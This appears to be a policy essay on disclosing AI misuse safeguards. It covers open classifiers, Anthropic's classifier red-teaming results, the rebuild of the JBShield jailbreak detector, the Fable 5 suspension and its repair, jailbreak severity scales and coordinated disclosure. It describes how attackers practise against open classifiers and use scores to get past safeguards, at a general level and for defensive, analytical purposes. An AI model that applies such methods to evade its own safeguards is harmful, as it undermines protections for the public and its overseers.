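Attackers can practise privately on a copy of an open classifier, so a real service may receive one attempt instead of thousands. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that releasing the models "can help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to develop ways around them. Krueger co-wrote the 2025 paper on probes, whose method resembles Anthropic's. This is consistent with his warning because describing a method gives an attacker much less than releasing a finished classifier.

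Adopters can get some protection by writing a policy that the attacker hasn't seen, setting a private threshold or training the downloaded model further on their own data. Researchers may also find ways to make the weights harder to fool. But attacks prepared on one classifier can work on another. McKenzie and colleagues found that a third of theirs carried over between systems built from different companies' models. A lightly retrained classifier is much more similar to the public copy than those systems were to each other, so more attacks would presumably carry over. Retraining also takes data and staff, which the small companies that Mavroudis had in mind are the least likely to have.

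Widespread adoption adds a risk, because a method that beats a popular classifier threatens every service that relies on it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worried that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would entrench one organisation's view of what safety means. Letting adopters write their own policies partly addresses his objection, but it does less to reduce shared technical weaknesses because the underlying model stays the same.

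Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defended the release differently, telling Nolan that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers may as well have open tools that stop less determined people. He said his group had come across a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. If that is typical, publishing a classifier barely weakens defenses. But the argument gets weaker as safeguards improve, and two months later Anthropic published results for a system in which paid red teamers had found hardly any serious weaknesses.

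An open classifier is still an improvement for a company that has none, even if skilled attackers can practise against it. The release poses the most risk to users of services that already had a similar but secret classifier. Mavroudis thought OpenAI probably considered this risk low for its own main models, because it has other safeguards and teams that test them. He expected some short-term problems, followed by defences that are hard to get around.

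### Constitutional Classifiers++

The classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues tested them further and found two kinds of weakness. Some harmful requests got through because no single part of the text looked harmful, and some harmful answers got through because they looked harmless without the question.

Both also made the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but under two such attacks its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would give about 25%. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that damaged the model less.

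An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing, replaced the request classifier. It needed no new training, because the existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The change increased the cost by half, since a larger model now had to check every answer.

To reduce compute, the researchers added a lighter first stage, which passed about a tenth of traffic to the more demanding classifier. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. Using a linear probe as the first stage reduced compute further. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

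Training a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each token as it appears. If two conversations start with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. The researchers instead gave the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. Both changes reduced attackers' success, and using them together worked best.

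The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, probably because it uses different signals. When the probe's score is high enough, the final system runs the separate classifier and combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs in paid red teaming. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

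| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-teaming queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the 2025 version added 23.7% to the computing needed. If the version in the table added about the same, the new system adds a little under 1%. That could matter a great deal for adoption, because smaller developers would struggle to justify a safeguard that raises their computing bill by a quarter. But a probe needs access to the guarded model's internal signals, so a company can build one for an open-weights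 model it runs itself but not for a model it rents from someone else.

The final system refuses only 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, compared with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

The evidence suggests that the newer system is more robust, but it is limited. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and none that answered all eight questions. In the 2025 public demonstration, attackers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate 1,736 hours would produce none about 63% of the time. The rate of high-risk jailbreaks per query fell by almost three quarters between the oldest design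 and the newest. But there were so few jailbreaks that a difference at least that favourable to the newest design would appear about 15% of the time even if the two were equally easy to beat. Pooling the three newer designs (8 high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 queries) lowers that chance to between 4% and 5%, which is better evidence that checking question and answer together helps.

Bounty participants also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but expert red teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI's automated attack, described in the previous section, defeated the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the final system guards. The institute may have faced an earlier version of the system, so this doesn't settle how strong the final version is, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on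 the bounty alone.

### How outsiders rebuilt JBShield

JBShield is an academic defence that detects jailbreaks from a model's internal signals. Its designers reported that it stopped every attack in some settings, but attackers who knew its design succeeded up to 53.4% of the time in the main tests of *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026).

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It relies on an earlier finding that refusal in many open models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal signals. RTV measures how the signals line up with this refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the request, while JBShield looked for each warning sign at one layer. They call the resulting 15 numbers a fingerprint.

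RTV is calibrated on fingerprints from 100 harmless and 100 openly harmful requests. It measures how far a new request's fingerprint lies from each group, using a distance that accounts for how much the fingerprint's 15 numbers vary within the group and how they vary together. The score is the smaller of the two distances, and RTV flags the request when the score exceeds a threshold. An openly harmful request resembles the harmful group, so RTV doesn't flag it and relies on the model's own refusal training instead. A jailbreak tends to resemble neither group. The typical attack against JBShield scored 7.1, compared with 2.7 for typical requests in both groups.

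RTV caught all 164 of the attacks that had defeated JBShield, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests. Derya and Sunar also tested RTV against an attacker who knew everything about it, including its calibration data and threshold. This attacker succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. The attacker's two aims conflict because changes that stop the model refusing also tend to make the fingerprint look less like that of a harmless request. Testing against a fully informed attacker follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and JBShield would have benefited from such a test before publication.

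The repair, RTV, is worse than JBShield at catching some older attacks. For one that uses natural-sounding language, RTV detects 58% and JBShield detects 77%. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary requests instead of 5%, RTV catches 81% of the attacks that beat JBShield. Even 1% is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system, although the two figures come from different kinds of traffic. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B, which is small and old by current standards. They also leave open whether RTV would withstand attackers who can manipulate the model's inputs more directly than by typing text.

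So RTV is not ready to protect a commercial product. Its value is that JBShield's public method let outsiders discover that the original result was too optimistic, work out why and offer a better approach, which others can now attack.

### Could trusted testers do the same?

A developer could get much of this scrutiny without publishing, by giving selected testers access. Anthropic's experience supports this. Cunningham and colleagues credit their robustness results to red teamers paid through HackerOne, and thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. They say further testing revealed the weaknesses of the 2025 design, and they don't credit any reader of the earlier paper. Some of the red teamers had probably read that paper, but nobody knows whether it helped them.

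Trusted testers also have advantages over the public. A developer can give them accounts exempt from bans and, in principle, thresholds or weights that would be dangerous to release. It can fix what they find before anyone else learns of it, and it can tell them what a useful report looks like. Anthropic gave its red teamers sample questions with marking guides and raised the top reward to $35,000. The researchers found that the samples improved the reports.

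But the developer decides whom to trust, what they may test and often what they may publish. Derya and Sunar, of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, needed no one's permission to study JBShield and had no reason to protect its reputation. Comparisons like Luo and Han's also require defences that outsiders can run side by side. A customer choosing between two secret classifiers has to rely on each company's claims or find a tester with access to both.

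Trusted testers can probably supply most of the scrutiny that matters for a leading company's hosted classifier, so finding weaknesses is a fairly weak reason for the company to publish working details. Publishing may be the only way for smaller developers to get expert attention, because government institutes are unlikely to spend months on a university project or a start-up's classifier, and few small teams can offer $35,000 for a jailbreak.

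Private testing also doesn't help other developers adopt safeguards. They can't copy a design from a confidential report or learn from it that probes reduce the cost of a classifier to almost nothing. Helping them do so is the stronger reason for a leading developer to publish, and a general description with test results is enough for that. Cunningham and colleagues published the architecture, the training method for the probes and the costs, all of which other developers can use, without releasing the classifiers.

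## How quickly a weakness can be repaired once it is known

When an outsider finds a weakness in a safeguard, the safeguard gets stronger only if the developer repairs it. The case for openness in software depends on developers patching weaknesses quickly and completely, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that weaknesses exposed by AI research would usually be so easy to fix. Experience with misuse safeguards has since provided some evidence on this question.

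### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it immediately, which tells users and attackers at the same time, or tell only the vendor, who may do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor a limited time to fix it and then publishes. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, write in an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers that this embargo traditionally lasted a few months, and that finders could meanwhile share the flaw privately with others it affected.

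One flaw may affect many vendors, and the person who finds it may not know all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the US, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It takes reports, works with the affected vendors on fixes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Because CERT/CC runs the process, no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

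Anderson's team found that vendors tend to put repairs off, so the prospect of publication matters. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues found that software vendors released patches for reported flaws sooner once the flaws were public, which is evidence that disclosure speeds up repairs. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an attack by studying the patch.

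A hosted safeguard largely avoids both problems, because the developer updates the only copy and attackers never receive the new classifier to compare with the old one. They can notice that a method has stopped working, but they can't see exactly what the developer changed. It is less clear how quickly and completely developers repair weaknesses.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the best-documented repair of a deployed safeguard, which took place in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving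 staff from other teams.

Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered its own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

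Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. It said that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

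Some outside specialists also thought the government had overreacted. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, argued that the controls harmed American cyber defence. She reported that the Amazon researchers had worked with code that had known flaws and with new code in which they had planted flaws. Techzine called the jailbreak minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but conceded that it knew very little about the specifics. When Anthropic made its statement, the government had given it only verbal evidence, so the public record of the weakness comes mostly from people who thought it unimportant.

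Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. As with the biology safeguards, blocked requests go to a less capable model, here Claude Opus 4.8. The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

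### What the repair achieved

The controls lasted 18 days, which is a rough upper limit on how long Anthropic needed to train and test the new classifier after the directive. Some of that time went to negotiations. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said weeks of talks had produced "significant progress". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in his department, also reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended.

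A repair in eighteen days is much faster than the four months allowed in the invented example. By that example's formula, it would leave 15.75 successful attacks on the leading model in a year, compared with 20 under secrecy. But the example assumed that the repair halved attackers' overall success rate, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the actual fix as a single filter tuned to block one technique.

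The repair was also less complete than a good software patch, which stops every attempt to exploit the flaw it removes. If each attempt against a 99% filter had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an account with dozens of blocks would probably attract attention, so the true risk could be much lower. The 99% is also Anthropic's own figure for the specific technique in the report, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles slightly different techniques.

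The new classifier flags honest users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 already blocked many such requests on purpose, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only low-risk material in the margin, as Anthropic says the Amazon method did. Anthropic had already made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier model, and the repair blocked still more.

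A developer that repaired every narrow jailbreak this way would gradually make its model less useful, unless it also corrected the false positives. Anthropic has promised to refine the classifier, and its later update to the biology safeguards shows that it can reduce unnecessary blocks. But it hasn't published how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the added false positives.

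Anthropic could also switch the product off, which vendors of installed software usually can't do. Moussouris had publicly described the technique by 22 June, more than a week before the repaired model came back, but nobody could use it on Fable 5 while the model was offline. Few developers would choose such an expensive precaution for a minor jailbreak, but it might be sensible for a serious one.

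Repairs also depend on records of what attackers did. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study and fix jailbreaks, and says the policy harms its relations with customers. Without such records, a company would find it harder to discover an attack that nobody reported.

### Blocking a whole class of jailbreaks

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and its June statement said people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. If so, a developer that can block only one technique at a time will always be behind attackers. It would do much better if each repair also stopped similar jailbreaks.

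Researchers have developed methods that aim to repair a weakness from a few examples. The developer collects some instances of a new jailbreak, has a language model generate many variations and retrains the classifier on all of them. Anthropic included rapid response to jailbreaks in its safeguards plan for ASL-3, the stricter protections it applies to its more capable models. The approach should work best against rewordings of a known jailbreak. It offers less protection against a new kind of jailbreak, because the generated variations all start from the known examples.

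FAR.AI's leaderboard test is indirect evidence that developers can stop large families of jailbreaks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built a tool to combine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

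| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Two developers had therefore blocked a wide range of combinations, probably including some they had not seen before. This doesn't make their models secure. FAR.AI deliberately used basic attacks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that someone else found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

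The leaderboard also weakens the argument that publicity forces repairs. Every technique in the test was public, and some developers had already defended against them, yet two of the four models still failed. Arora and Telang's finding about software may therefore not apply well to AI developers, who differ a great deal in how much they spend on safeguards. Other things differ too, and the test did not measure how quickly any developer responded to a particular publication. After someone publishes a jailbreak, some developers may fix it within weeks while it keeps working on other developers' models, which is a reason to warn every affected developer before publishing.

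### Rating a jailbreak before and after publication

Developers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, so they need some way to decide which repairs come first. Software vendors use a common severity score, CVSS, but AI developers had no equivalent when the government suspended Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It covers jailbreaks that help with hacking and rates them on four axes:

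- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

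The total points determine a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. The company rating the jailbreak can raise the calculated level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but can't lower it.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with several kinds of attack well enough to speed up a skilled hacker, though using it takes practice and repeated attempts. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public. The scores in this example are invented and, for simplicity, run from zero to three on every axis, as in the Frontier Model Forum's later version of the scale.

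| Axis | Kept confidential | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 8 |

Publication changes only the last axis. It doesn't affect ease of weaponisation, because Anthropic measures that from the point where the attacker already has the technique. The total rises from 5 to 8, which could raise the level, depending on where the boundaries lie. The levels are roughly exponential, so moving up even one would make the jailbreak several times as serious and justify a much faster response.

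Secrecy reduces the confidential jailbreak's score on Anthropic's scale but still leaves it at five points, whereas perfect secrecy would remove the danger completely in Shapiro and Siegel's model. Anthropic's approach seems reasonable, because someone else may find the same jailbreak independently, even if the reporter can be trusted.

Publication also makes no difference to a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the Amazon report, that jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0, even after the technique became public. The government could have disagreed about the facts,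 but with an agreed scale both sides would at least have known to check what other models could do.

By contrast, *Jailbreak Evaluation* from 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, doesn't consider whether a technique is public, so the hypothetical jailbreak would get the same score in both cases. It scores techniques from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the answers are. The score is useful for comparing techniques, but not for deciding how urgently to repair one. The Forum's version is still a draft. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

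These scales rate jailbreaks, but their discoverability scores can also help judge the effect of publishing how a safeguard works. Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work. If a paper about the classifier cut those months to days, the score should rise even if nobody had published the jailbreak. That rise would roughly measure the harm from publication, C₀ − C₁.

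### Who can report a jailbreak, and what they can say

Coordinated disclosure works only if the person who finds a weakness can reach the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find jailbreaks often can't. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report them. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the two companies use bug bounties that researchers must apply to join and that require a non-disclosure agreement.

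The agreements are broad. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not know whether they can legally warn the other companies. The companies also grade the reports themselves. Anthropic awards bounties at its own discretion, using an internal rubric, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer has a reason to grade reports low, because admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts its reputation.

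Anthropic is more open about other weaknesses. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for flaws in its computer systems, it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a similar channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it once they have coordinated the timing, and report it to other developers, though the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two kinds of jailbreak differently because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk.

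Developers also have a security reason to be stricter about weapons. If a jailbroken model reveals a software vulnerability, the software's owner can usually fix it, but nobody can recall instructions for a pathogen. This justifies keeping a jailbreak secret until it is repaired, but it is a weaker argument for keeping it secret permanently. A developer could reply that a repaired technique may still work on other models, and FAR.AI's results support that. But then the developers of those models need to know about it, and the agreements make it harder to tell them.

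Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the company relies on reporting tools inside its products and says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree with Google, citing methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them on fixing a single known technique, which Anthropic blocked within weeks. Google has a stronger case on general robustness, since Anthropic had to double its team before launch to build safeguards that it still expects someone to break.

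Even if Google is right that repairs are slow, that justifies a longer embargo rather than the lack of a reporting channel. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they could flag a harmful answer but couldn't describe the method that produced it. Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a record that a developer knew about a risk could help someone prove negligence.

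Both authors accept that some secrecy is necessary. Someone who posts a powerful jailbreak on social media lets anyone use it until the developer responds. A software user who hears of a flaw can stop using the program, but the potential victims of a weapon can't protect themselves that way. In coordinated disclosure, the finder usually threatens to publish everything if the vendor misses the deadline. That threat is much harder to justify for a weapons jailbreak, because carrying it out would punish a slow developer by endangering other people.

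Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that avoid most of this problem. The harmful answers and full prompts would stay confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had repaired the weakness or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. If the developer missed the deadline, the public would learn that a serious weakness remained, but not how to exploit it. This would put less pressure on the developer than publishing the method, but might be enough if customers and regulators paid attention. In the Fable 5 case, a report that reached the government privately led to a repair within weeks, but only after the government had taken the product off the market.

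Overly strict confidentiality agreements can also make leaks more likely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead of accepting indefinite silence, and they warn that others might sell them. They quote a commenter on OpenAI's bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 who had relevant interests but thought signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". When agreements deter such people, developers receive fewer private reports of weaknesses.

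In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would grade reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments under a limited embargo, and pay finders from a fund that the developers share. It would also publish how long each developer took to repair its model, which would show whether Anthropic's 18 days is typical or whether it moved that fast only because its best public model was offline. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

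## Publishing in part: what is disclosed, withheld and shared privately

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms while keeping the prompts confidential. Developers already divide information about their own safeguards in a similar way, publishing some, sharing some with competitors, governments or hired testers, and keeping the rest to themselves. They often cite security as the reason for withholding details, and outsiders can rarely check whether it is the only reason.

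### From blocked topics to weights

At level 1, Anthropic's list for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers gives dozens of examples. The classifiers are meant to stop every request for ransomware, for sabotage of power or water systems, and for other uses that help attackers far more than defenders. They are also meant to stop penetration testing and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Finding flaws that other models and tools can already find counts as low-risk, though the classifiers still block a large fraction of such requests. Debugging and log analysis count as benign.

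Anthropic published the list to start a discussion about where developers should draw these lines. Attackers learn little from it that they couldn't learn by asking for ransomware and seeing the request fail. They also can't tell from the list alone whether a borderline request would get through. For example, Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and that boundary moves whenever another company releases a better model.

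Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It doesn't treat tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and it doesn't try to prevent them. A company that publishes these instructions can't rely on their secrecy to stop misuse, so it needs other safeguards.

Anthropic has published less about biology. In August 2026 it announced that Fable 5 now answers more everyday health and teaching questions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model. Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's constitution but doesn't include the new rules in the announcement, although it published a constitution for chemical weapons in 2025. It doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that the 2025 rules belonged to a research project, whereas the 2026 rules protect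 a product that Anthropic believes could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

At level 2, Anthropic and OpenAI have described their two-stage classifier systems. Anthropic has also disclosed that it uses more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact, and that it exempts some users from the blocking classifiers. Attackers can learn from this that monitoring exists, but not which patterns lead to a review.

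At level 3, developers publish success rates and how many hours they spent on red teaming, but usually withhold the attacks that worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes, in general terms, five kinds of weakness that government testers found. Anthropic had already fixed some of them. When it disclosed the existence of one recent universal jailbreak, it was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

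The 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers starts to withhold details at Level 4. Besides the constitution, Sharma and colleagues printed the templates that present text to the classifiers and the formula that training minimises. They say in a footnote that they left out other details for security reasons, but don't say what kind of details. These could be the final threshold values, the mix of training data or the attacks used in training, and some of these would help an attacker much more than others.

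At level 5, companies mostly release classifiers for other people's products and keep their own private. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard but kept the stronger Safety Reasoner. Google released ShieldGemma but keeps Model Armor, its commercial filter, proprietary. Anthropic has published more than either about how it trains a classifier that it doesn't release. An outsider can run OpenAI's open classifier but can learn more from Anthropic's papers about a system that guards a leading model, so the companies can't simply be ranked by openness.

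### What UK AISI withheld

Researchers who attack safeguards also publish only part of their work. Davies and colleagues at UK AISI defeated the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and told Anthropic and OpenAI at least six weeks before publishing. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute's help and were working on countermeasures when the paper came out. The researchers published the main idea but withheld the code, the successful attack strings and many details of the method.

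The paper gives three reasons for publishing anything. First, the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no single patch will remove the weakness, and waiting for one would delay publication indefinitely. Second, sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar methods already. Third, the main lesson, that developers should look for patterns across many requests, helps defenders well beyond the two companies.

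The argument about sophisticated attackers depends on whether they would have the information without publication, and Davies and colleagues offer no evidence about what such attackers know. They did test whether the public paper was enough to build the attack, by watching experienced research engineers try. The engineers still needed substantial further research and development, though the paper doesn't give the number of engineers or the time they needed. Few people who withhold details check in this way that the omission makes a difference.

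### Sharing between competitors

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share information privately under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part in the first stage. They can share three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as the identity of a likely attacker, and dangerous capabilities of the models. Recipients may use it only for listed purposes related to safety and security. For example, a company may use a competitor's report to test its own defences, but not to make its product more attractive.

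The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop datasets and guidance for handling dual-use requests, and plans to share some tools that it considers too sensitive to publish. It credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures showing how large they were.

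The members gain most, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Companies outside the Forum miss these warnings. They include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's test, and Alibaba, whose open models other people build on. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. But membership alone doesn't make a model secure. Google is a member, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro did second worst in the same test, against techniques that were already public.

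The categories also cover attacks better than defences. Members can warn each other about a jailbreak, but none of the three categories covers the design of a good classifier. Members do exchange some safety methods. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share its approach to a nuclear classifier, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, so that other developers could build similar ones. A small company outside the Forum depends on this information also being made public.

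Every company that joins adds staff who could leak what they receive, and a joint collection of working jailbreaks would be more useful to a thief than any one company's. The limits on use depend on members following an agreement whose full text isn't public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, says its writer therefore couldn't find out how the Forum would enforce the agreement, if at all. It also suggests that companies might agree to share with each other what they wouldn't publish, because private sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. If so, members will receive some information that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. This would also suggest that companies leave some research unpublished to avoid embarrassment, as well as for security.

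To protect this candour, the Forum recommends that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a legal duty to report to regulators, because companies would share less if it did. The argument is reasonable, but a government might then not hear about a weakness that six companies are discussing.

### Government testers

Government testers have seen most of level 4, much more than the Forum's members are known to exchange. Anthropic gave UK AISI and the American body CAISI prototypes of its classifiers before launch, and versions of its models with every degree of protection, including none. The testers also received details of the design, lists of known weaknesses and the detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests, and they could see the classifiers' scores directly. UK AISI confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it unpublished tools and safeguard details, and CyberScoop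 reported that the two companies' cooperation extended to classifiers and training data.

The testers found several universal jailbreaks. In one case, Anthropic redesigned part of its system to address the underlying type of weakness instead of blocking one method. Anthropic says that the documents let testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", and that the scores helped them refine their attacks.

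Anthropic uses this point to argue for giving testers access, but it also supports keeping the same material from attackers. If the documents saved government experts a lot of searching, they would save a capable criminal some too. Anthropic didn't measure how much, and it gave the testers everything at once, so the relative value of the constitution, the design and the scores is unknown. The scores are probably the most useful, since UK AISI's later attack didn't have them and needed far more requests as a result.

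The developer and its users gain directly from this testing. Other developers learn only what the testers or the company later publish, and customers often learn only the verdict. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, CAISI tested the new safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes CAISI's researchers as calling them "extraordinarily strong", but its source for the quotation is Anthropic. A verdict relayed by the company whose product passed is weaker evidence than a report from the testers. UK AISI's paper is stronger evidence because the institute published an unwelcome result under its own name.

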